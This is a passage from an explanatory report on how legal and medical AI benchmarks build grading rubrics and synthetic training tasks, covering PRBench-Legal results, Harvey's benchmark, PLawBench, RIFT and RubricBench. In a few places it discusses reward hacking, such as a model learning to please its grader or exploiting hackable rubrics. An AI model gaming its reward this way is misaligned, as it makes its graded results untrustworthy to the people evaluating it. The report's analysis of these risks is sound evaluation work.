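The loop thus narrowed the gap between the solvers in law, although it had widened the gap in computer science. More lenient rubrics would probably have raised both solvers' scores, so the strong solver's steady average suggests that the questions themselves became easier for the weak solver to answer. A wider spread of scores helps because fewer groups have equal scores and the differences between answers are larger relative to grading errors. It does not strengthen each training step, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

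Kulikov and colleagues also report that the share of tasks rated highly suitable for GRPO rose from 5% to 52%. This figure is weaker evidence, because the model that gave the ratings also decided which tasks to accept.

The loop needs a lot of computing but no work from lawyers. The solvers wrote eight answers per round over an average of five rounds, or about 40 answers for every accepted task. Only 2,800 of the 7,800 documents led to an accepted task.

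### The result on PRBench-Legal

Kulikov and colleagues trained the 4B model on 2,800 tasks of each kind, with eight answers per task and Kimi's rubric scores as the reward. To test the legal data, they needed questions that Kimi had not written, so they used PRBench-Legal, the 500 legal questions in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which have rubrics written by lawyers. Half of the questions form a subset called Hard. Kimi graded the models' answers, and then GPT-5 graded the same answers.

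| Model | All questions, GPT-5 | All questions, Kimi | Hard subset, GPT-5 | Hard subset, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no extra training | 0.280 | 0.245 | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| 4B, trained on plain tasks | 0.377 | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.233 |
| 4B, trained on tasks from the loop | 0.441 | 0.393 | 0.315 | 0.266 |
| 397B, no extra training | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.277 | 0.226 |

A model with 4 billion parameters thus overtook one about a hundred times as large. However, the larger model had not been trained on such tasks, and might well have regained its lead if it had been. The result shows that a developer can make a small model competitive on such questions, which matters to a law firm that wants to run a model cheaply on its own computers.

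On the full set of questions, plain synthetic data accounts for 60% of the total gain when GPT-5 grades the answers and 66% when Kimi does. When Kimi reviewed the plain tasks, it rated 45% as having low suitability, but it rated another 41% as medium, and those evidently taught the model a good deal. The loop adds 6.4 points under GPT-5 and 5.0 under Kimi. The loop-trained model still ranks first under both graders with a second scoring formula, which gives explicit credit for avoiding the errors that negative points penalise.

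The model might have learned more if the tasks had become harder as it improved. Autodata adjusts each task to the weak solver's ability before training, and a task that gives mixed results at first can become easy later. In Koyluoglu's mathematics experiments, choosing problems once at the start gave only half to two thirds of the benefit of choosing them continually.

### What GPT-5's grades can and cannot confirm

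Kimi wrote the training tasks, graded the solvers' attempts, decided which tasks were good enough and supplied the reward. A model trained this way might simply learn to write answers that Kimi grades highly. GPT-5's grades largely rule this out as an explanation for the final scores. Using rubrics written by lawyers, GPT-5 ranked the loop-trained model first, and its grades showed a slightly larger advantage over plain data than Kimi's did.

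GPT-5 did not examine the training tasks, however, and Kulikov and colleagues do not mention a lawyer who did. A filter sends back questions that mention a year before 1940, but the paper describes no check on whether a later court overruled the decision behind a task. The strong solver offers some protection, since it would probably fail a rubric that was wrong throughout. A single wrong criterion could easily pass, because the strong solver misses about 30% of the points even on accepted tasks. If a rubric gave points for stating that every merger counts as an assignment, the careful answer, that it depends, would lose those points, and training would make the model less likely to give it. The higher PRBench score shows that such errors did not outweigh the benefits overall, but they could still have made the model worse in particular areas of law.

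*Judging the Judges* (2026) argues that a reward is unreliable where two graders strongly disagree about an answer, and proposes giving such an answer the group's average reward so that it has no effect on training. The researchers could not detect these cases because Kimi was the only grader during training. Errors that favour one answer over another still affect training, but general strictness or leniency would do little harm because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. For example, GPT-5 gave every model between 3 and 5 points more than Kimi on the full set, and a difference of that kind would mostly cancel out.

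GPT-5 and Kimi may also make the same mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues found that two of the three graders they compared with legal and financial experts agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but neither GPT-5 nor Kimi was among the three. Both could be too generous to long answers that touch on many points. Length alone does not guarantee a high PRBench score, since three of the models that Akyürek and colleagues tested wrote nearly twice as much as the best ones. But Kulikov and colleagues don't report how long their model's answers were before and after training, so one cannot rule out that the graders favored longer answers.

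A second grader also cannot show whether the gain extends beyond PRBench. The loop was designed with this benchmark in mind from the start. The reviewing model's instructions name performance on PRBench-Legal as the goal. The challenger's instructions describe the benchmark's questions as messy and full of competing issues, and give the two solvers' scores on it, 24.5% and 35.8%, as reference points rather than targets. The published prompts don't leak the test, since they contain none of its questions, but they do convey its style.

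Question length is part of that style. Kulikov and colleagues present the shorter questions as a by-product of the reviewing model's feedback, which happened to bring them closer to PRBench's relatively short ones. But their published prompt automatically sends back any question longer than 1,000 characters. The plain tasks, which averaged 1,569 characters, evidently had no such limit. Practice with PRBench's format could therefore explain part of the loop's advantage. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the loop-trained model also led on 100 new questions of the longer, plain kind. Testing the models on a different legal benchmark would do more to resolve this than using another grader.

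It is also unclear how much the rewriting contributed. Kimi had rated nearly half of the plain tasks, about 2,600, as medium or high suitability. Training on those alone would have shown whether selection works as well as rewriting, at a fraction of the cost, but the researchers drew their plain tasks at random from the whole pool.

In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics, the loop's advantage was much smaller. On problems from existing benchmarks, with answers that a model could check against a reference, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1% with plain data and to 51.5% with the loop's data. On a separate set of questions from the loop, 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the trained model finished within the length limit and the original had not. Questions that look better suited to learning may therefore help for reasons other than improved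 reasoning.

### Why the same tasks may not separate frontier models

Kulikov and colleagues propose their method for making both benchmarks and training data, but a good training task for a 4B model can be useless for ranking the strongest models. The table below gives invented pass rates for three criteria of the change-of-control task.

| Criterion | 4B model | 397B model | Frontier model A | Frontier model B |
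|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the customer's right to terminate | 60% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Finds the consent requirement | 15% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Sees that the consent clause may not cover this type of merger | 0% | 5% | 70% | 35% |

The first two criteria separate the small model from the large one, but frontier models A and B both satisfy them almost every time. Only the third shows that A is better at legal work than B. It is useless for training the 4B model, because every attempt fails it. It also lowers the strong solver's score, so the loop rates the task lower. The legal challenger is also instructed to drop skills that even the strong solver lacks. The loop therefore tends to remove the criteria that could distinguish A from B.

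Older legal tests can separate small models from large ones but can hardly separate the best models from each other. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of October 2026, the top three models scored 88.6%, 88.5% and 88.3%, while two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, scored 52% and 70%. PRBench-Legal, which uses lawyers' rubrics, spreads current models further. Scale AI, which maintains it, listed scores from 24.8 to 61.2 in early December 2026, although neighbouring models often tied within the margin of error. These scores aren't comparable with the trained 4B model's 0.441, because they come from a different grader, OpenAI's o4-mini. It is unknown whether the tasks from Autodata's loop could rank such models, because the researchers report no frontier model's scores on them.

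To use the method for training a frontier model, a developer would need an even stronger solver. Kulikov and colleagues suggest giving the same model more computing time or access to information that the weak version lacks. In law, the strong version could read the court opinion behind the task, but it might then succeed merely by repeating the opinion. In that case, the gap between the two versions would show which facts the weak one was missing, not which reasoning it could learn. A lawyer's answer would be a better standard, but writing it would take the expert hours that synthetic data was supposed to save.

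## How is a rubric for a specialist task built?

An expert writing a rubric has to decide, before seeing any answers, what a good answer must contain and how much each part is worth. The invented rubric for the change-of-control memo has five criteria. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the collection of longer tasks the company released in May 2026, includes a full-scale version of the same assignment with 57 criteria.

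### From a data room to 57 criteria

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Harvey's team started from matters that practising lawyers had handled and broke them into the pieces of work that a partner would give to an associate (a junior lawyer). They then built a pipeline that generates scenarios and documents to produce tasks in bulk.

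In the published example task, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, a buyer is acquiring a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The agent gets a one-sentence instruction to review the data room (the documents a seller opens to a buyer) for change-of-control and assignment provisions and write a comprehensive report for the deal team. The data room holds 19 files, including licences, credit agreements, a lease and an excerpt from an annual report. The agent has to work out which files matter, since only some of them do.

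Harvey planted nine legal issues in these files. Each issue has between four and nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. In paraphrase, four of the 57 criteria are that the report:

- identifies that the Pinnacle licence changes from exclusive to non-exclusive after a change of control
- calculates the total financial exposure
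- sets out a single timeline of the consents and waivers that the deal needs
- reconciles the agreements' inconsistent definitions of a change of control.

A grader can check the first by looking for one statement. The other three require the agent to combine several contracts, so an agent that overlooks one may fail that issue's criteria and then the total and the timeline.

A report completes the task only if it meets every criterion, whereas BigLaw Bench gave partial credit. Grupen and colleagues justify the change by arguing that a single missed risk could alter the price or come to light after the sale. The new rule fits that concern, but an otherwise perfect report fails if one of the 57 criteria is wrong or too strict.

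LawNext, a legal technology news site, points out that Harvey sells products in the market its benchmark measures, and that Harvey's own team chose what counts as good legal work. The announcement calls the criteria expert-written but doesn't say how many lawyers wrote them, how long the work took or whether a second lawyer would have chosen similar ones.

### Who writes the criteria, and at what cost

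The construction of PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark, is better documented. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 legal experts, both practitioners and doctoral candidates, who had all passed China's national legal qualification exam. One expert drafted each case and its reference answer, a second reviewed the draft blind, and senior experts settled disputes. Professors at two universities then audited a random 20% of the cases.

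At three hours per question, the 850 questions took about 2,550 hours. The researchers estimate the labour cost at more than 100 yuan (about $14) a question, or at least $12,000 for the whole set. If they paid little more than this minimum, the rate was under $5 an hour. At an illustrative $200 an hour for an American attorney, the same hours would cost $510,000.

Part of this time went into making the questions realistically messy. A client may say he was "defrauded", for instance, when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. In the consultation tasks, the client's story also leaves out facts that decide the case, and each criterion names one fact the model should ask about. To write such a criterion, the expert has to know which missing fact would change the advice.

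Other makers have published less about how they worked, but the size of their rubrics varies widely.

| Rubrics | Written by | Tasks | Criteria per task | Maker's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal experts | 1,250 | About 60 | Harvey sells legal AI tools |
| PLawBench | 39 legal experts | 850 | About 15 | Alibaba develops the Qwen models, which it tests |
| PRBench | Legal and financial experts | 1,100 | About 18 | Scale AI sells training data |
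| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 525 | About 2 | OpenAI sells models of the kind it tests |

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, is based on clinicians' real chats with AI. It uses the same scoring formula as BigLaw Bench.

A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect its benchmark's tasks and criteria than the results. A company that sells contract-review software will naturally test contract review, and one that sells training data benefits if its rubrics show that models still need more data. The results don't always favor the company that built the benchmark. Alibaba's ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first with 69.7%, while Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max scored 64.8%.

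Experts can save time by writing a single rubric for many similar tasks. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that a 26-item rubric for summarising a court case took more than ten hours of expert work. They applied it to 100 cases, so it took little more than six minutes per case. But the rubric's items are only headings, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. The correct content for each case comes from a summary written by a person, which can itself take more than ten hours for a complex case. The method therefore saves time mainly where good reference answers already exist.

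Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, already had a source of criteria in its own catalogue. Its Practical Law service has more than 650 editors with experience of legal practice, who write step-by-step checklists for lawyers. *The brains behind the bot* (Ashraf, 2025) describes how the company turned these checklists into rubrics for its AI assistant, CoCounsel. An automated grader applies the rubrics to early versions, and attorneys then grade the improved output. The first round of evaluation used to take days for a single clause and weeks for a complex workflow. An engineer quoted by Ashraf says the checklists shorten the process "by days or weeks".

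These checklists have two limitations as rubrics. First, they are written for a type of transaction, so a grader can use them as a prompt to look for consent requirements, but they can't specify which contract contains one. Second, CoCounsel also draws on Practical Law for its answers, so if a checklist omits a step, the product may omit it too, and the rubric will not reveal the gap. The attorneys' later review is the main protection against this.

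### Yes-or-no criteria and bundled ones

Harvey and many other rubric makers use yes-or-no criteria. Nagl's review finds that graders agree better on these than on partial credit or finer scales, and in one study outside law, experts agreed almost perfectly. The attorneys who graded Legal Research Bench agreed far less, so the format alone doesn't ensure agreement. Some of the improvement is also artificial, because two lawyers who would give a paragraph 3 and 5 out of 5 may both tick "yes".

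In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) objects to relying on yes-or-no criteria alone. Two answers may mention the right legal standard, but only one may apply it to the facts and deal with competing interpretations. A criterion that checks only whether the standard appears gives both full credit. Thomson Reuters, where Alexander works, therefore also has attorneys rate answers for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use.

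The example is a good argument against criteria that check only for a mention, but a weaker one against yes-or-no criteria in general, because a lawyer can also write a yes-or-no criterion that requires the memo to apply the standard to the facts. Scores can be much lower when the grader checks the content instead of looking only for a mention. Ruan and colleagues found that models could produce something under more than 67% of the headings in their rubrics, but the best model of early 2025 scored an average of 26.8% when the content was compared with the reference answers.

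A lawyer writing a rubric also decides how much to put into one criterion. Suppose a criterion gives six points for identifying all three required consents. A memo that finds two earns nothing, but it would earn four if the lawyer split the criterion into three worth two points each. If the original criterion instead required at least one of the three consents, a memo that found one would earn all six points, and splitting the criterion would reduce its score to two.

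Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured this effect on HealthBench Professional in *Are We Grading Properly?* They split the bundled criteria, divided each criterion's points equally among its parts, and had the same automated grader mark the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the model and grader, in conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, and rose by 19 points in those with an "all of" criterion. A grader that had become stricter or more lenient overall would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction.

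Many conversations contain no bundles, so the overall effect was smaller. Splitting every bundle lowered the average scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. On MentalHealthBench, a similar test with many criteria that deduct points, splitting raised most scores because a model that made one of several listed mistakes now lost only part of the penalty instead of all of it.

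Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled criteria, though they concede that a bundle may be intentional. In legal rubrics, it often will be. For example, a lawyer might protect the buyer by getting a customer's consent before the sale or by negotiating a lower price in case the customer leaves. If either is good advice, a rubric that gives separate points for each penalises a memo that clearly chooses one.

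The effect of splitting also depends on how the criteria are combined into a score. Under Harvey's all-pass rule, splitting an "all of" criterion makes no difference, because the report must satisfy every part anyway. If the score is instead the share of criteria passed, an issue with nine criteria counts more than twice as much as an issue with four, even if only the second could stop the deal.

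Nagl suggests a middle course, with one step for each piece of legal work the answer should contain and a few yes-or-no requirements in each step. On four US law exams, the most detailed rubric produced the best agreement with the professors, but four exams are too few to be conclusive.

### Weights, and credit for reasoning

In one PLawBench example, a couple divorced on paper but kept living together, and the question is who owns some lottery winnings. The rubric gives 10 points for the conclusion, 20 for the facts, 30 for the analysis and 20 for the statutes. The answer shown earned full marks for its conclusion but only 49 of 80 points overall, because it omitted the motive for the divorce, a possible misunderstanding about a receipt and a statute. A grader without the rubric had given the same answer 76.5. Shi and colleagues chose this example to make their case, but it shows how a correct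 conclusion can hide gaps in the reasoning.

Nagl also recommends giving credit for arguments rather than bare results. A rubric that rewards only the expected result encourages guessing and penalises anyone who argues well for a different defensible result. This could be a problem for the severity ratings in Harvey's rubrics. If a criterion accepts only "high" and a careful lawyer could defend "medium", a report that gives "medium" fails the whole task.

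PLawBench goes further and gives credit for reasoning only if the steps are in the correct logical order. This works for a legal tradition in which students learn a fixed sequence, but it would work less well for the change-of-control report, because a good report may begin with the risk that matters most to the board.

Some German examiners assign every point to a step of the expected solution. Others reserve a share, typically 15 to 25%, for structure and style. A third group reserves some points for the overall impression. Nagl rejects the last approach because a second grader could not check how those points were awarded. He would accept a small reserve, perhaps a tenth of the total, if the grader gives written reasons for using it. Such a reserve could reward a sound solution that the rubric's author did not foresee.

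A rubric also has to account for errors so serious that they outweigh everything else. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, an automated grader was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam in public procurement law. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examination committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rule that caps the score after such an error might have prevented this, but nobody has tested it.

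### When one question decides whether the next arises

Legal questions often depend on each other. Suppose a contract forbids a company from assigning it without consent. Question A, worth four points, is whether the planned merger counts as an assignment. Question B, worth six, is who must consent, by what date, and what happens if they refuse. Question B arises only if the answer to A is yes. The table applies Nagl's rules for such cases to four invented memos.

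| Contract and memo | Question A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| The clause is ambiguous. The memo argues convincingly that the merger is not an assignment, and stops. | Full credit for the argument | Not applicable, so the memo neither gains nor loses points |
| The contract expressly includes mergers. The memo overlooks this, answers no, and stops. | Loses points | The omission follows from the first error and is not a second one, but the memo gets no credit for work it doesn't contain |
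| The contract expressly excludes mergers. The memo answers yes and then describes the consent procedure correctly. | Loses points | Earns credit, because the step is right on the memo's own assumption |
| The contract expressly includes mergers. The memo answers yes but gives the wrong deadline for consent. | Full credit | Loses points for the deadline, which is a new error |

German examination law forbids examiners from counting the same error twice, but lets them decide how much weight to give a wrong answer to A. An expert who writes a rubric for an automated grader must decide this in advance. The expert must also ensure that the grader records why a step is missing, because the first two memos would look the same in step B if the only options were "met" and "not met".

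If step B is marked as not applicable, the grader must still decide whether its six points count towards the total. If they do, the first memo scores only four out of ten, or 40%, for a defensible answer. If they don't, it scores four out of four for much less work. Nagl therefore recommends a separate path for each defensible answer, weighted by the quality of work it demands rather than by its length. The path for "no" could offer its own six points for work such as analysing the governing law and explaining the risk that a court might disagree.

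Alternatively, the task can require the writer to discuss step B whatever they conclude on step A, as some German exams do. A client would usually want this too, because the lawyer's answer to A could be wrong. A memo that takes an unforeseen path should go to a human examiner. If a memo contradicts itself, for instance by treating consent as both necessary and unnecessary, the grader must not pick whichever version scores higher.

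Harvey's benchmark scoring has no such provisions, since the grader judges each criterion independently as pass or fail. Harvey can avoid many of these problems by drafting its fictional contracts so that only one answer is defensible. That makes grading easier but removes some of the uncertainty that lawyers deal with in practice. By October 2026, Nagl had found no study that tested an automated grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

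### RIFT, a list of the ways rubrics fail

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) set out to classify the faults of rubrics systematically in *RIFT*. Most of the team works at Snorkel AI, which sells training data. They collected 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, for tasks such as following instructions, programming, creative writing and research.

Three experts first wrote down whatever they thought was wrong with a batch of rubrics, without preset categories. GPT-5.2 sorted these critiques into a draft list of faults, which the experts revised. They then labelled a new batch, noted any faults the list did not cover, and revised the list again. After four rounds, they agreed that no new types of fault were appearing.

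The result is a list of eight faults in three groups. The first three in the table below make grading inconsistent, and the researchers call them reliability failures. The next two are content validity failures, where the criteria don't match the task. The last three are consequential validity failures, which make the final score less useful. The low-signal example is invented, and the others come from the researchers' guide.

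| Fault | Example | Agreement among experts (kappa) | Detection by GPT-5.2 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Non-atomic (bundled) | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, without the correct totals | 0.73 | 0.44 |
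| Misaligned or rigid | Five academic citations required in a haiku about winter | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Missing criteria | No check of length or subject line for a 200-word email that needs a subject line | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hackable | Points for ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Low signal | "The memo discusses the contracts" | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Redundant | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand | 0.70 | 0.64 |

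The experts agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of 0.64. They agreed least on bundling and on whether a requirement was too rigid. Both judgments depend heavily on how strict a grader thinks a rubric may be.

F1 combines the share of flagged rubrics that really have the fault with the share of faulty rubrics that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. Roughly 70% of the rubrics had subjective wording, so a detector that flagged every rubric would score above 0.8 on that fault, not far below the 0.86 reported. The 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria is a better result, because that fault was less common. GPT-5.2 did not correctly identify any hackable rubric, although there were few to find. Nagl recommends a more direct test, which is to submit answers that deserve almost no credit, such as a copy of the facts, and see whether they earn points.

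These faults seem to affect grading, but the effect measured so far is weak. On two of the sets, rubrics that led an automated grader to disagree with people's preferences averaged 3.66 faults, compared with 3.15 for the rest.

A later version of RIFT adds a ninth type, badly set weights. In its example, a memo has to recommend whether to keep a project frozen. The rubric gives five points each for the file name, an error figure and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation could still score 15 out of 16. The researchers also compared the weights in 48 human-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of which criteria were essential. In ten of the rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

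For the same version, the researchers deliberately damaged good rubrics with one type of fault at a time. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 57% for a language model asked directly. Real rubrics are harder to diagnose because they can have several faults at once.

### Physicians' rubrics under the same test

None of the original 85 rubrics came from a medical or legal benchmark. Dixit and Hosseini applied the list to HealthBench Professional, using GPT-5.4 as the detector. It flagged 65% of the physicians' criteria as misaligned or rigid, 41% as subjective and 30% as bundled. In 98% of the conversations, it found that the rubric lacked a criterion the task required.

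The figures varied widely depending on which model looked for the faults. Across five models, the share of bundled criteria ranged from 11% to 30%, and the share of hackable rubrics from 2% to 42%. Pairs of models agreed little on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault, but the same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) on whether an answer met a criterion. No physicians labelled the faults, so it is unclear which model was most accurate.

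Some of the flags may also reflect how specialists write rubrics. A rubric with about two criteria per conversation will almost always leave something out, perhaps because the physician chose to test only what mattered most. A model can also flag a criterion as too rigid because the question never mentioned the requirement. Harvey's instructions average 50 words and leave out some things a partner would expect, such as a timeline of consents, because knowing to include one is part of the skill being tested. A detector's flags are therefore more useful for choosing which criteria an expert should reread than for counting bad ones.

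## Can a model write the rubric in the expert's place?

One lawyer working at the pace of PLawBench's experts would have needed more than four years to write the 2,800 legal tasks and rubrics that Meta's researchers used to train their small model. Meta had Kimi write them instead, and other developers who train on thousands of specialist tasks have the same reason to use a model.

Whether a model can replace the expert depends on what its rubric has to do. The rubric may only have to read well to a specialist, it may have to rank answers as an expert would, or it may be just a draft for an expert to review. Evidence that a model's rubric is good enough for one of these purposes can be weak evidence that it is good enough for the others.

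### What the model starts from

*RubricHub* (2026) sorts most methods into three families. The model writes criteria from the task alone, extracts them from documents that people wrote, or infers them from pairs of better and worse answers. Another starting point is an expert's solution, which many law exams include. The table shows an invented example of a criterion that each method might produce for the change-of-control memo.

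| Starting point | Possible criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | "Identifies all relevant provisions" | The model may not know what the right answer contains |
| A reference answer | "Finds the consent requirement in the services agreement" | It covers only one defensible approach |
| Rubrics or checklists for similar tasks | "Discusses whether the merger is an assignment" | Some requirements may not fit this deal |
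| Pairs of better and worse answers | "Says that consent is needed before the sale closes" | Somebody has to rank the answers first, and a fault common to both goes unnoticed |

The instructions given to the model also affect the rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the model the task and a set of answers, and tells it to write specific pass-or-fail criteria without vague words such as "good". It also forbids criteria that answer the question directly. In law, that rule would exclude many of the most useful criteria, such as Harvey's requirement that the report state that the Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive.

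### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a grader gains from a human rubric compared with one it writes itself. They collected pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
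- The worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- The final answers alone could not settle which was better, and grader models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they compared them.

This left 1,147 pairs, mostly general chat, coding and science. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final rubrics had four to six criteria. The table shows how often five of the graders picked the better answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

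| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven graders tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Using more compute did not close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% even when it generated up to 32 rubrics per task, but it reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

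The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead graders. This also explains how two of the graders could do worse than guessing. But a model's own rubric can make its grading worse even on ordinary pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks of answer pairs, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own.

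### What model-written rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The researchers call these hallucinations, although some may be sensible points that the annotators left out. The method with the best recovery, CheckEval, starts from general headings that people chose, so even a little human guidance may help.

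When writing rubrics, models often overlook that a task cannot be done as asked. One user wanted Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and define what it would cover. The model's rubric required particular software libraries instead, and the grader then preferred code that was falsely presented as complete. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's gave credit for a calculation with an invented one.

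Lawyers constantly deal with incomplete instructions. PLawBench's consultation rubrics include criteria about missing facts, which are the kind of criteria that the models in RubricBench tended to omit.

A model's rubric can sound sensible and still miss what experts would check. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench questions. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers what she should do if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, and deducts points for recommending manoeuvres she cannot perform on herself. Given only the question, Qwen wrote ten broader criteria about warning signs and transfer to a hospital, and missed both points.

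Qwen also got the signs wrong on five of its ten criteria, which describe good behaviour but carry negative points. For instance, an answer that "does not downplay the urgency" of complications loses four points. The positive criteria are worth 17 points and the negative ones deduct 17, so an answer that does everything right scores zero.

### Similar wording, different scores

Dhole and Agichtein's remedy is to have a program find the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to each new question and add their physician-written rubrics to the prompt as examples. They then had a small model grade one physician-written answer to each of 300 questions, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' own.

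| How Qwen wrote the rubric | Similarity to physicians' criteria (0 to 1) | Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| With 20 random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| With 20 similar examples | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |

The physicians' rubrics gave an average score of 0.366. Sign errors like those in the labour example probably explain much of the negative average in the first row. Retrieval gave the best results, but its rubrics were more repetitive, for example rewarding advice to transfer the patient and separately penalising its absence. In the labour example, the retrieval-based rubric also gave seven points for recommending a birth plan, although the woman was already giving birth.

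The last row shows why comparing wording is not enough to judge a rubric. Qwen was trained with reinforcement learning that partly rewarded it for writing criteria similar to the physicians'. Its criteria were slightly closer to the physicians' than those produced with random examples, but its scores agreed much less with those from the physicians' rubrics.

Even the correlations are little help in judging ranking, because each question had only one answer. They show whether the two rubrics gave high scores on the same questions, not whether they would rank competing answers to a question in the same order. A second test measured whether the grader preferred the physician's answer to a deliberately bad one, and retrieval again did best. But the bad answers were written to satisfy a rubric for an unrelated question, so they were probably easy to spot.

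*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) found a similar problem in grading short exam answers. The generated rubrics were more detailed than the human ones and gave concrete examples, but replacing the human rubrics with them did not consistently preserve accuracy. On one set of science tasks, the human rubrics were based on the number of scientific questions a student raised, while the generated ones were based on depth of understanding. A teacher might well prefer the second standard, but the grades were based on the first.

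### Where generated rubrics have matched human ones

The strongest evidence for generated rubrics comes from Sun and colleagues. They argue that models tend to describe what good answers have in common, such as clarity, when a rubric needs to tell two close answers apart. They therefore showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs from a set of about 36,600 that people had compared, and asked which criteria distinguished the better answer from the worse. This produced a bank of roughly 1,000 reusable criteria. For a new question, a small network picks six of them, and the grader compares answers a and b by

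F = Σᵢ αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ(a, b).

Here zᵢ measures how clearly criterion i favours a over b, wᵢ is the criterion's learned importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the question. If F is positive, a wins. During training, the system looks for pairs that it gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin, and adds criteria that separate them.

On RubricBench, this method reached 82.8%, against 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the grader wrote itself. With four other graders, it reached 77% to 82%. A model can therefore match human rubrics on difficult pairs without anyone writing a rubric for each question.

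The conditions were favourable, however, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed pairs with overlapping text, but the rest may still reflect the same raters' tastes. Much of the gain came from the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six criteria counted equally. On safety questions, human rubrics still did clearly better, at 92.5% against 83.8%.

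The method would be harder to use in law. A firm would need lawyers to compare thousands of pairs of memos, and a bank of general criteria would be no more specific to the deal than Thomson Reuters' checklists. But the bank could add useful general checks to a task-specific rubric. The learned and human rubrics led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and when they differed, each was right about half the time.

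Generated rubrics have also done well in essay scoring. Nagl cites a 2025 study by Keno Harada and colleagues in which a model repeatedly revised its rubric against essays that people had already scored. The revised rubric performed as well as detailed human-written ones. This method requires graded answers, and the rubric may reflect the graders' habits as well as their standards. Without such feedback, adding detail can make a rubric worse. In another study Nagl cites, the grader agreed less with people after a model added detail to human-written rubrics.

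In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) uses a model to write rubrics, guided by experts' advice on how to write them. It tests ranking better than Dhole and Agichtein's study does, because it scores the same eight answers to each question with both the generated and the expert rubric. On two of three benchmarks, the method's scores tracked the expert scores more closely than those of any other generation method, and on the third it roughly tied for first. Being the best of the methods compared is a weaker result than equalling the experts. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from flaws in the expert rubrics, since those in the third benchmark list many facts that the question does not ask for.

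### Rubrics from expert solutions: the Korean bar exam

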